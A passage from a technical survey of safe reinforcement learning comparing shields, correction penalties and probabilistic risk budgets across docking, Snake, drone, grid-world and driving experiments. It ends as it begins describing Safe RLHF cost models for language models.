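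A correction penalty gives the agent an incentive to propose safe actions, and in theory any positive penalty is enough. If the filter replaces a proposal with another action, the agent could have proposed that action itself, with the same result and no penalty. An optimal policy therefore never needs correcting. The penalty doesn't have to exceed a shadow price, as a violation penalty does, because the agent gives up no task reward by proposing the safe action itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make a similar argument about optimal policies, but they caution that the penalty's weight affects what an agent learns in practice and that the agent's proposals are not guaranteed to be safe after training.

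The penalty's weight matters because a learning agent can't predict exactly where the filter will correct its actions, and the actions it proposes vary while it explores. To avoid corrections, it must keep some distance from the limit, which reduces its reward. If the penalty is tiny, the agent does better by staying at the limit and being corrected.

A correction penalty teaches a shielded agent which proposed actions are penalised, but not what would have happened if it had taken them. An agent trained without a shield has that data because it has made mistakes and observed the consequences.

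### 880 agents, tested with and without a shield

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, ran the largest such test described here. They had tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found that the comparisons often gave the safe method an advantage. Some studies, for example, had given only the safe agents easier starting states or tuned only the safe method's settings. When Hamilton and colleagues removed these advantages, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

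For their own study, they trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, shield and training method. They then tested each finished policy 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

In the main task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit falls as it gets closer, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres. The agent earns 0.0125 points for every metre of approach and 1 point for docking. The task has a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional version. In a simpler task, the agent has to keep a pendulum within about 57° of upright.

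The four shields combined two ways of finding the safe set with two ways of correcting an action. A shield either used a safe set the designers had defined in advance or simulated a backup controller to check whether that controller could still keep the system safe. It then corrected the action either by replacing it with the backup controller's action or by projection.

There were five training methods:

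- no shield and no penalty;
- no shield, with a penalty for violations;
- a shield, with no penalty;
- a shield, with a correction penalty;
- a shield, with the reward credited to the action the shield executed.

The table gives docking results for agents trained with PPO and tested with the shield off. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the average number of violations per attempt.

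| Task and shield used in training | Violation penalty, no shield | Shield, no penalty | Shield, correction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, defined set, replacement | 68% / 1.1 | 83% / 155 | 89% / 1.2 |
| 2D, defined set, projection | 69% / 1.2 | 23% / 127 | 80% / 153 |
| 2D, simulated backup, replacement | 93% / 1.0 | 34% / 148 | 46% / 148 |
| 2D, simulated backup, projection | 76% / 1.0 | 19% / 115 | 77% / 156 |
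| 3D, defined set, replacement | 89% / 0.9 | 55% / 134 | 93% / 1.0 |
| 3D, defined set, projection | 89% / 1.3 | 54% / 133 | 89% / 6.0 |
| 3D, simulated backup, replacement | 79% / 0.9 | 44% / 152 | 92% / 1.2 |
| 3D, simulated backup, projection | 80% / 1.3 | 0% / 90 | 0% / 78 |

The agents in the first column of results had no shield in training, so the type of shield can't have affected them. In the 2D task, the four groups of ten agents still ranged from 68% to 93% in how often they docked successfully. Differences of 20 percentage points in docking success can therefore be due to chance, but the differences in violations are far too large to be explained that way.

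Agents trained behind a shield without a correction penalty learned almost nothing about the speed limit. In the 2D task, they docked on 85 to 96% of attempts with the shield on, but it corrected them 137 to 290 times per attempt. With the shield off, they had 115 to 155 violations per attempt, compared with 126 to 144 for agents trained with neither a shield nor a penalty.

The correction penalty solved the problem in some cases and not in others. With replacement and a defined safe set, the agents needed about one correction per attempt in 2D and none in 3D, and without the shield they violated the limit about as rarely as the agents trained on violations. In three of the four 2D cases, however, the penalty hardly reduced violations after removal. (In the last 3D case, the shield overruled the agent on practically every step. Even the agents trained with a violation penalty docked only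 3% of the time when it was on.)

### Why the correction penalty worked only sometimes

One possible explanation is that the penalty for corrections was small. Each correction lost the agent 0.001 points, the same amount it earned by moving the spacecraft 8 centimetres closer. At the speed limit 100 metres out, it earned about 0.005 points per one-second step, so it could be corrected on every step and still gain points. The penalty for violating the speed limit was at least 0.1 points, equal to the reward for 8 metres of progress, so agents that learned from violations faced a deterrent at least a hundred times stronger.

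Some of the shielded agents probably faced the stronger deterrent too. In the 2D task with replacement and a defined safe set, agents trained without a penalty scored −22.5 on average with the shield on. A successful docking earns 2 to 2.6 points and their 242 corrections subtracted only 0.24, so nearly all of the loss must have come from speeding. This shield apparently let the spacecraft slightly exceed the speed limit while slowing it down. With replacement and a simulated backup, similar agents scored 2.0, so the shield in that case kept the spacecraft within the limit.

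Hamilton and colleagues list both deductions for the training methods that use a penalty. If they applied both, an agent behind the leaky shield lost 0.1 points for nearly every correction, and one behind the strict shield lost 0.001. Only the first agent learned to do without its shield. The two 3D cases with replacement fit this pattern. The scores suggest that both shields leaked, and in both cases the agents trained with a correction penalty learned to do without the shield.

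In the 2D cases with projection, the agents with a correction penalty found a solution with a smaller penalty. They stayed under the speed limit while the shield corrected them about 200 times per attempt, for a total penalty of 0.2 points. Projection also begins correcting well before a violation. In 2D with a defined safe set, it corrected the agents trained on violations 135 times per attempt, although they broke the limit only about once without it.

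Hamilton and colleagues conclude that replacement with a defined safe set is the best shield to train with. They argue that it leaves the agent more room to explore because it intervenes only at the last moment. That may be true, but if the shield let some violations through, the agents trained with it also learned directly from those violations, which a shield is supposed to prevent.

### The pendulum, SAC and the overall verdict

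Dependence on the shield was not a problem in the pendulum task. PPO agents trained behind a shield with no penalty kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps in every test, with or without the shield. The task reward was highest with the pendulum upright, so maximising it also kept the agents away from the limit. The docking reward instead favoured speed and pushed the spacecraft towards its limit. A designer can expect dependence mainly in tasks where the reward pushes the agent towards a limit, which are also the tasks that most need a shield.

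Crediting the executed action worsened PPO's results. Without the shield, the pendulum agents trained this way failed after 65 steps on average, and the docking agents never docked. PPO compares how likely its old and new policies are to choose each recorded action, so it needs actions that the policy itself chose. For algorithms of this kind, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues store the action the agent proposed. SAC can learn from actions that its policy did not choose, and its performance on the pendulum did not drop when Hamilton and colleagues credited the executed action.

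SAC agents rarely docked under any training method, so their results are little help in judging the trade-off between safety and performance. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the reward, which had been designed for PPO.

They conclude that shaping the reward generally matters more than exploring safely. They found that a violation penalty without a shield was the most effective training method, but they recommend a shield with a correction penalty if training itself has to be safe.

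This is some of the best evidence for penalties, but the study's criterion favoured them. Hamilton and colleagues defined the most effective method as the one whose agents did best without a shield, and their results tables don't count violations during training. The task also suited a penalty, because the spacecraft lost points as soon as it was speeding, the loss far exceeded anything it could gain, and it could slow down and carry on. A penalty for a rare and fatal collision would have been much harder to learn from.

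### Snakes that never learned to avoid each other

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The snakes move through a network of corridors, and one wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting the other snake off. A violation is a collision with the other snake or with the agent's own body.

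The agent chooses a direction at every crossing. While its snake is still in the corridor, the shield calculates the probability that each direction leads to a collision over the next steps if the agent plays as safely as it can afterwards. A strict shield blocks directions with a probability above 1%, and a permissive one blocks those above 50%. If every direction exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the safest.

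Könighofer and colleagues suspected that an agent would not learn which moves are dangerous if the shield only blocked them, so they also built an "informed" shield. Whenever this shield blocks a direction, the agent records a reward of −100 for it, the same as for losing a game, whether or not the agent would have chosen that direction. The agent can therefore learn that a move is unsafe without making it.

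Deep Q-learning agents, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, trained for 270,000 steps. All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield. These are the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent, which meant getting dangerously close.

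| Training | Wins without shield | Reward without shield | Wins with shield | Reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.1 | 913 | 96.0 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 39.1 | 906 | 93.3 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 60.3 | 919 | 97.5 |
| Permissive informed shield | 741 | 45.1 | 925 | 96.9 |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had trained without one was clearly the best. Penalising blocked moves recovered less than half of the wins that the strictly shielded agent had lost. With the shield on, the four policies won between 906 and 925 games, a spread small enough for chance alone to explain. The policy that learned from its own collisions needed no retraining to work well with a shield. This supports Alshiekh and colleagues' suggestion to add a shield only at deployment, if the designer can accept collisions in a simulator.

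The penalty for blocked moves worked better for a more cautious agent, whose rewards favoured eating apples and gave it nothing for cutting off its opponent. When this agent was trained with the strict shield, the penalty significantly reduced collisions after the shield was removed, though the agent trained without a shield still had the fewest. The penalty did not help when the agent was trained with the permissive shield.

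The threshold probably explains the difference between the shields. The permissive shield blocks only moves that are more likely than not to end in a collision, so the agent receives no penalty for a move with a 30% risk. The 30% figure also assumes that the agent plays safely afterwards. During training, the shield enforced some of that safe play at the next crossings, but nothing enforced it once the shield was removed.

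Könighofer and colleagues offer another explanation for the reckless agent's results. It was penalised for moves that could lead to a collision several steps later, while an unshielded agent is penalised for the move that causes the collision, and the more distant connection may be harder to learn. The missing data may also have contributed, because a shielded snake gets little practice in positions where one wrong turn ends the game.

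### How much a larger correction penalty helps

Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the correction penalty to future work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied it by a factor of 1,000 in their first drone simulator. When they removed the filter, the return collapsed at the two smallest penalty weights.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
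| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that performed best with the filter on, at $\alpha = 1$, was almost useless without it. At $\alpha = 10$, the average return was the same with or without the filter, but removing it raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50, so some flights probably still went badly.

Every policy still violated constraints in flight without the filter, even when its return was preserved, though larger penalties led to fewer violations. The returns of agents trained with violation penalties rose when the filter was off, from 210.3 to 222.2 at $\beta = 0.1$, because the agents could then follow the part of the path outside the permitted region.

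More recently, in *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) studied agents that balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a hovering quadrotor. The agents choose both a control command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals reduce communication and computing, so they earn more reward. A shield predicts the tilt at the end of the interval. If the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold, the shield substitutes a standard balancing controller and the shortest interval. Each correction subtracts 100 points from the agent's reward, at least five times the most it can earn in a step with the settings used for these comparisons.

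Haroon and colleagues found that agents trained from the start without the shield or the correction penalty did worse than agents trained with both. Without them, the average interval was 0.266 seconds rather than 0.385 for the pendulum, 0.167 rather than 0.308 for the cart, and 0.222 rather than 0.281 for the quadrotor. This shows the combined value of the shield and penalty in training, but not how a policy trained with the shield would behave if the shield were removed afterwards.

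The frequency of corrections is a better measure of how much a policy depends on its shield. The best policies trained with deep Q-learning needed a correction on 0.37% of decisions for the pendulum, 0.04% for the cart and 1.96% for the quadrotor. Policies trained with SAC needed none on any of the three. A test in which the shield never intervenes would go the same way without it, so these SAC policies did not depend on their shield under the test conditions. This fits the drone results, in which a large correction penalty also reduced dependence.

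A penalty this large also has risks. PPO agents failed on the pendulum at every setting Haroon and colleagues tried, either using very short intervals or repeatedly triggering the shield. Haroon and colleagues think algorithms such as SAC cope better because they store rare, heavily penalised steps and learn from them repeatedly. PPO had been the more successful algorithm in the docking task, where the penalties were much smaller.

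Haroon and colleagues also trained agents without a shield, using a Lagrangian penalty for the same predicted violations. With deep Q-learning, the tilt exceeded the threshold on 8% of steps for the pendulum and 35% for the quadrotor, but never for the cart, where the agent chose intervals about half as long. They count zero such violations for the shielded agents "by construction", but their proof concerns an overall measure of distance from balance and doesn't rule out the tilt briefly exceeding the threshold. The shielded agents also kept their shield in the test, so this comparison again doesn't separate the effect of training with a shield from the effect of deploying with one. On a more detailed quadrotor model, a SAC agent with a Lagrangian penalty also had no violations and matched the shielded agent.

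### If the shield always stays on

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that a policy's dependence on the filter is not a problem if the filter is always on during use. Könighofer and colleagues similarly conclude that a policy trained behind a shield needs one afterwards. This is a good answer if the shield is reliable, because the filter and the policy form one system and the policy's performance without the filter is irrelevant. The designer can then choose $\alpha = 1$ for the drone, because it gives the highest return with the filter on.

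The argument is weaker if the shield sometimes makes mistakes, because a policy that depends on the shield gives it more chances to fail. Suppose a shield misses one in every 1,000 actions it should correct, independently each time. A docking agent that needs 242 corrections per attempt has a 21.5% chance of at least one miss, compared with 0.1% for an agent that needs one correction. Both agents would look equally safe in tests with a perfect shield.

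A shield may also take too long to compute. In Snake, the calculation took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps, but the time grew exponentially and averaged more than 10 seconds for horizons close to 30. Könighofer and colleagues can't guarantee a maximum time, so they recommend their method only where the agent can wait for the answer. A drone in the air, for example, can't pause the way a snake in a corridor can.

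A policy's ability to do without its shield in tests is no reason to remove the shield, either. Haroon and colleagues' cart policy hardly ever needed correcting under normal conditions, so an unshielded test under those conditions would have suggested that the shield was unnecessary. But when they reduced the simulated mass by 30% without retraining, the shield intervened on 13.9% of decisions, and the policy remained stable.

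It is therefore sensible to keep the shield on and also train the policy to need it as little as possible. For the simulated drone, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 lowers the return with the filter on by only 1.6%. If the filter then fails in flight, the drone may still break its limits, but on average it follows the figure-eight as well as before instead of losing the path almost completely.

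## Shields whose model is uncertain or learned

Even a shield that is always on is only as good as its model. Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shields from an exact model, and the shields blocked every action that could lead to a violation. On a slippery floor, where almost any movement might end at a wall, such a shield would block nearly every action, so the designer has to permit some risk. The simplest rule permits a small risk at each step, but an independent 1% risk per step gives about a 63% chance of at least one violation over 100 steps.

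### A risk budget for the whole episode

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the limit per step with a budget for the whole episode. Before training, an algorithm calculates a number $\beta(s)$ for every state $s$. This is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from that state, or a slight overestimate of it. During training, the agent observes its remaining budget $q$ along with the state. When it chooses an action $a$, it also assigns a new budget $q(s')$ to every state $s'$ that might follow. The shield permits the choice only if

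$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, q(s') \le q \quad \text{and} \quad q(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

A state that violates the constraint has $\beta = 1$, so a 2% chance of hitting a wall uses at least 0.02 of the budget.

Suppose the wheeled robot starts with a risk budget of 5% and its policy keeps choosing steps with a 2% risk. After the first step, the remaining budget $q'$ must satisfy $0.02 + 0.98q' \le 0.05$, so it is at most 3.06%. After the second, it is at most 1.08%, which is too little for a third. The robot may still take the third step with probability 0.54 and a safe action otherwise, because the inequality only has to hold on average when the agent randomises. The total risk is then exactly 5%. The four-step shield of Könighofer and colleagues did not track the risks an agent had already taken.

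Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every shielded policy that depends only on the state and the remaining budget stays within the limit, during and after training. If $\beta$ is exact, the best shielded policy also gets as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit. For the two-route robot with a 5% limit, the shield lets it take the short route on at most half its trips. The best policy is therefore the 50:50 mixture, which no fixed penalty could make the only optimal policy.

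The proof assumes a finite number of states and exact knowledge of every transition probability that matters for safety. It also assumes that the limit can be met from the starting state. The model can leave out anything that does not affect safety. For a version of *Pac-Man*, the researchers ignored the coins and modelled only the positions and directions of the player and the ghost, which still gave more than 100,000 states.

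The limit applies to each episode separately, so a 1% limit permits about ten violations in 1,000 training episodes. This is acceptable in a simulator but perhaps not on a real robot.

### Why a shield cannot permit every safe policy

The budget method requires the agent to plan how it will divide its risk. An ordinary policy has no such plan, and Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield for arbitrary policies must therefore involve a trade-off.

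Their example has five states. In the wheeled-robot version, the robot enters a left or a right corridor, each with probability 0.5. Both corridors have a shortcut that always ends with a wall touch, and the designer tolerates touches on at most half of all trips. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both will touch a wall on every trip. When the robot chooses the shortcut in the left corridor, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one. Permitting the shortcut in both corridors lets a policy break the limit, while blocking it in either interferes with a policy that was safe. Heck and colleagues show that such an example exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0 the conflict disappears, because whether an action is safe no longer depends on what the policy does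 elsewhere.

The budget method avoids the conflict because the agent commits to a budget for each corridor before it knows which one it will enter. With a total budget of 0.5, it can assign 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

For policies without budgets, Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield and a pessimistic one. The optimistic shield assumes that the policy behaves as safely as possible in all the situations that didn't arise. It adds up the extra risk along the path so far,

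$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big),$$

and intervenes when the total exceeds the slack in the limit. Here $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching step $k$ by this path, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable risk from the state, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable risk after the policy's choice $d_k$. In the left corridor the shortcut adds $0.5 \times (1 - 0) = 0.5$, which is just within the limit. The same is true in the right corridor, so this shield permits both and the robot always touches a wall. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other corridor and permits neither shortcut. It guarantees the limit, but in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk.

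A better compromise is to permit one shortcut and block the other. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually, starting with one that permits only the safest actions. After each episode, they consider the choices the policy proposed and permit a new one if the total risk would stay within the limit even for a policy that always made the riskiest permitted choice. The updates have to wait until the episode ends, because a shield that updated during the trip would permit the left shortcut whenever the robot was on the left and the right shortcut whenever it was on the right.

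The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone. Its policy ignored safety and, without a shield, had a 24% probability of crashing. The shield with a local rule blocks a choice only if that choice alone raises the risk by more than a set amount.

| Shield | Limit 5%: crash probability | Limit 5%: choices permitted | Limit 20%: crash probability | Limit 20%: choices permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
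| Strict | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Local rule | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built during use | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from logs | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

At the 20% limit, the local rule permitted everything and the drone exceeded the limit. The local rule failed much worse in a power-management task, where a policy reached the forbidden state with probability 47.9% under a limit of 1%. The gradually built shields stayed within their limits in every test, apart from small statistical errors in simulation.

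These shields can permit a risky choice only after observing the sequence of events that leads to it, so they learn little from a policy that rarely repeats itself. When the drone chose its actions at random, these shields permitted no more than the strict shield did. They also need a fully known model. The tests used policies that had finished training, so the results don't show how the shields would affect learning.

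### How the permitted risk affects training

Two other experiments do cover learning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the budget method on small tasks with limits between 0.1% and 5% per episode. Agents trained with PPO behind the shield stayed within the limit throughout training and learned each task within 100,000 steps. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty and CPO also appeared to learn the constraint, but earned much less reward on every task.

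The shield slowed learning most in the tasks where safety changed the best route. In two grid worlds, the agent had to get past lava, and 4% of its moves went in a random direction. Plain PPO learned almost immediately to head straight for the goal. The shielded agent needed much longer because the risk budget only limited how much risk it could take, and it still had to discover the safe route, a bridge or a detour, by itself.

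*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* includes a set of grid worlds, *MiniGridSafe*, that comes with a shield. Like the shield for *Snake*, it limits the risk of each action, calculated as if the agent will play as safely as possible afterwards. In one task, the agent had to cross sloping, slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction of the slope. It received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% and without a shield, and averaged five runs of each.

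A threshold of this kind works like a minimum distance from the lava. In a simplified version where every move has a 10% chance of slipping one tile towards the lava, an agent next to the lava has a risk of about 10%. Two tiles away, it would have to slip twice in a row, so the risk is about 1%, and three tiles away it is about 0.1%. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% then prevents the agent from using one more row of tiles.

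With both thresholds, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava until the end of training. Its penalty of 1, the only one Pranger and Könighofer tried, may have been below the shadow price, since a route with some risk may earn more than a detour when early rewards count for more.

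In their second task, a patrolling opponent tried to catch the agent, which lost 1 point if caught and 0.01 for each step. The shield allowed no avoidable risk, based on worst-case assumptions about the opponent's movements. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the unshielded agent's reward stayed low and it was caught at a steady rate. Both agents had the same reward function, and the shielded agent's results showed that avoiding the opponent earned more, so the size of the penalty can't explain why the unshielded agent didn't learn to do so.

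The thresholds in this study apply to single actions, so they don't limit the total risk. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the least dangerous one. Either could explain the few remaining violations in the lava task.

### Estimating the probabilities

All these shields depend on the probability that the floor will make the robot slip. A designer who doesn't know this probability can measure it, but relying on a simple average is risky. If a tile makes the robot slip on 2% of crossings, there is a 13% chance that 100 test crossings include no slips. A shield built from that average would treat the tile as perfectly safe.

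Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a range for each probability instead. If no slip occurs in $N$ crossings, the upper end of their range is

$$1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N},$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted chance that the range misses the true value. With $\tau = 0.05$ and 100 crossings, the upper end is 3.6%. But all the ranges in the model have to be right at once, so a model with 1,000 transitions needs a $\tau$ of 0.00005 to be correct with 95% confidence overall. The upper end then rises to 10%, and it takes about 1,000 crossings to bring it down to 1%.

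The shield uses the same budget as before, but it assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges. If all the ranges contain the true values, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit in the real environment. The 95% confidence applies to the data collection as a whole, so at most one data set in 20 gives a range that misses its true value. A shield built from such a data set has no guarantee in any episode. With more data, the ranges narrow and, under further technical conditions, the best permitted policy approaches the best safe one.

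The method still needs some prior knowledge, because observations alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. The designer must know either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability any possible transition can have. If that minimum is 1%, for example, enough observations can rule out an unseen transition at the chosen confidence level.

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the researchers could build them. With very few samples, they sometimes couldn't, because the ranges were so wide that no policy met the limit in the worst case. Shields based on simple averages often missed the required level with small or moderate samples, although their agents frequently earned high rewards. The safety measurements came from only 15 test episodes at a time, averaged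 over three seeds, which is too few to tell a 1% violation rate from a 3% one, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the test results are.

Sampling takes many moves and can itself be dangerous. The smallest grid in the 2025 paper had 81 states and four actions, so taking 1,000 samples of each state-action pair would require 324,000 moves, while the agent trained for only 25,000 steps. Some of the sampled moves would be onto a bomb. The researchers assume that the data come from a simulator, where violations harm nobody, or from earlier use of the system. A real robot that had to collect the data could violate the constraint more often before training than a penalised agent would during training.

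### A learned estimate of future cost

Listing transition probabilities isn't practical for machines with continuous states. *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps the budget but replaces the model with a neural network, called a backup critic, that estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. The budget now limits expected cost, as in a CMDP, instead of the probability of a violation.

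When the agent's proposed mixture of actions has an estimated cost above the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. For example, if the budget is 5, the proposal's estimated cost is 8 and the lowest-cost action's is 2, the shield takes the lowest-cost action half the time, since $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$.

The guarantee depends on the critic's largest error $\Delta$ over all states and actions. With a starting budget of $x_0$ and a discount factor $\gamma_c$ for costs, the expected cost is at most

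$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1 - \gamma_c}.$$

For $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the second term is $200\Delta$. With an error of 0.1, the bound allows a cost of 45 when the budget is 25, and keeping the excess below 1 requires an error below 0.005. The designer can't tell from the bound how safe a particular agent is, because nobody can measure a neural network's largest error over every state, including states the agent has never visited. The bound is weakest at the start of training, unless the critic has already learned from other data. The proof that the shield allows near-optimal reward covers only deterministic environments.

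In tests on a running task and a circling task, ProSh had low costs throughout a million training steps. Of the five other methods, only PPO-Saute was comparably safe, and it earned less reward. These results are better than the bound suggests, probably because a critic can be accurate in the states an agent visits even if it is badly wrong elsewhere.

### Learning which manoeuvres are safe

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned shield with several penalties. A simulated car had to reach a goal in LogiCity, a city laid out as a grid. In half the episodes it was school time, and pedestrians stood on the shortest route. The car earned 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An episode ended when the car reached the goal, committed a violation or hit the time limit.

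Ascari and colleagues started from a one-step shield, in which hand-written rules use sensor readings from the four neighbouring cells to give the probability that an action is safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this number and rescales the results to add up to 1. This shield doesn't account for dangers two cells ahead, so they applied the same method to whole manoeuvres, such as driving north to the next junction. Researchers call such multi-step actions options. A manoeuvre is safe if every step in it is safe, which depends on what the car meets along the way.

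A neural network learns to estimate this from experience. After each step of a manoeuvre $o$ that takes the car from $s$ to $s'$, the estimate for $s$ moves towards

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\big[\beta_o(s') + (1 - \beta_o(s'))\,\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s', o)\big],$$

where $\beta_o(s')$ is the probability that the manoeuvre ends at $s'$. If the next cell contains a pedestrian, the first factor is 0 and so is the target. One cell further back, the action itself is safe, but the target now includes the low estimate for the next cell. After enough trips, the low estimate spreads back to the junction where the car decides which way to go.

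The table shows the settings Ascari and colleagues tried for the two penalty methods, both applied to the choice of manoeuvre. On the large map, a forbidden military zone forced the car into a long detour. On the small map, the car repeated its previous action 30% of the time regardless of what it chose, so braking could fail. Violation counts are totals over 500,000 training steps, averaged over five seeds for the fixed penalties and three for the Lagrangian ones.

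| Penalty | Large map: return | Large map: violations | Small map: return | Small map: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.1 | 0 | 140 | 0.72 | 112 |
| Fixed, 0.25 | 0 | 144 | 0.69 | 111 |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 0 | 147 | 0.68 | 110 |
| Fixed, 0.75 | 0 | 139 | 0.70 | 104 |
| Fixed, 0.9 | 0 | 147 | 0.70 | 94 |
| Fixed, 1.0 | 0 | 145 | 0.68 | 99 |
| Lagrangian, selected settings | 0.60 | 773 | 0.72 | 77 |
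| Lagrangian, zero cost limit and largest step size | 0 | 206 | 0.70 | 86 |

With a fixed penalty, the car never learned to reach the goal on the large map. An agent with no penalty did, so the penalty must have prevented it. A violation already ended the episode and forfeited the point for reaching the goal, so the optimal policy on this map avoided violations without any penalty, which means the shadow price was zero. Adding a penalty could only make standing still more attractive, as with the parked robot. A penalty of 0.01 might have done less damage, but the lowest value in the sweep was 0.1. The Lagrangian results show the same problem. Settings that raised the multiplier slowly let the car solve the task with around 800 violations, while settings that raised it quickly often stopped the car from learning.

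In the main comparison, with ten seeds per method, the learned shield worked much better. When the network learned during training, the car solved the large map with 87% fewer violations than the unprotected agent and 83% fewer than the Lagrangian one. If the Lagrangian agent had roughly as many violations as in the earlier runs, the shielded car had about 130. The agents trained with fixed penalties had a similar total but never reached the goal. When the network had learned beforehand, violations during training were close to zero.

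On the small map, all the methods came close to the optimal return. The shield that learned during training had 79% fewer violations than the best fixed penalty, 80% fewer than the Lagrangian penalty and 75% fewer than the one-step shield. With pretraining, the reductions were 98 or 99%. The advantage over the one-step shield makes sense because a car that brakes only when it is next to a pedestrian will sometimes fail to stop. On the large map, the car with the one-step shield had few violations but never reached the goal. This comparison is less informative because that car chose single steps instead of manoeuvres, and an unprotected car that did the same also failed.

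The extra computation was moderate. On the large map, 100,000 steps took 156 seconds with a network that learned during training and 104 seconds with a pretrained one, apparently excluding the pretraining time. The same number of steps took 115 seconds with the Lagrangian penalty and 95 seconds with a fixed penalty.

### What the learned shield needs to know

The learned shield makes dangerous manoeuvres less likely but doesn't forbid them. If the policy gives a 97% probability to a manoeuvre that has only a 5% chance of being safe, and 1% to each of three safe ones, the car still chooses the dangerous manoeuvre 62% of the time after the shield reweights these probabilities. Ascari and colleagues prove that the safety of a manoeuvre is well defined and that repeated exact updates find it, but they don't prove a limit on violations while the estimate is still wrong. The estimate also stops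 at the next junction, so it can rate a manoeuvre safe even if every route from there is dangerous.

The experiment assumed correct rules and perfect sensors. The network learns from the same rules and sensors that the one-step shield uses, so it can't correct their mistakes. If the sensors never registered cyclists, the network would learn to treat a street full of cyclists as safe. A penalty has the same weakness if it relies on the same sensors.

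The near-zero result for the pretrained shield covers only the 500,000 steps of policy training. Ascari and colleagues give no count of violations for the pretraining. Yet a network can learn that a manoeuvre leads into pedestrians only from data in which it does, or from similar cases. When the shield learned during training, the policy gathered such data itself, with roughly 130 violations by the estimate above. Pretraining moves violations to an earlier phase, as did the 1,000 episodes of random actions that Dalal and colleagues used to train their safety layer.

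A learned shield must learn about danger from data, as a penalised agent does, but it can use the data more efficiently. The safety of a manoeuvre doesn't depend on the policy that chooses between manoeuvres, so the shield's network can learn from trips made under any policy, and its estimates remain valid if the designer changes the car's goal. A penalised agent mixes information about danger with information about one particular task.

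Not all the data have to come from violations. The hand-written rules identify a step into a pedestrian's cell as unsafe before the car takes it. On the large map, where the car always executes the chosen action, a designer could stop it one cell short during pretraining and still record the step as unsafe. This would not always work on the small map, where the car would sometimes fail to stop.

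## Language models: harm penalties in training and constraints at generation

The simulated car in LogiCity had sensors that detected a pedestrian in the next cell, but no sensor detects harm in a chatbot's answer, because harm depends on what the words mean and what a reader might do with them. Researchers therefore train a neural network to imitate people's judgements of harm and use its output as the cost. The rest of the CMDP is easy to define. The state is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the language model.

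### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the language model to earn a higher predicted reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split this feedback into helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked each pair separately on both, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model $C$, which should give harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative one.

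Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as $C \le 0$ for every response. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0,$$

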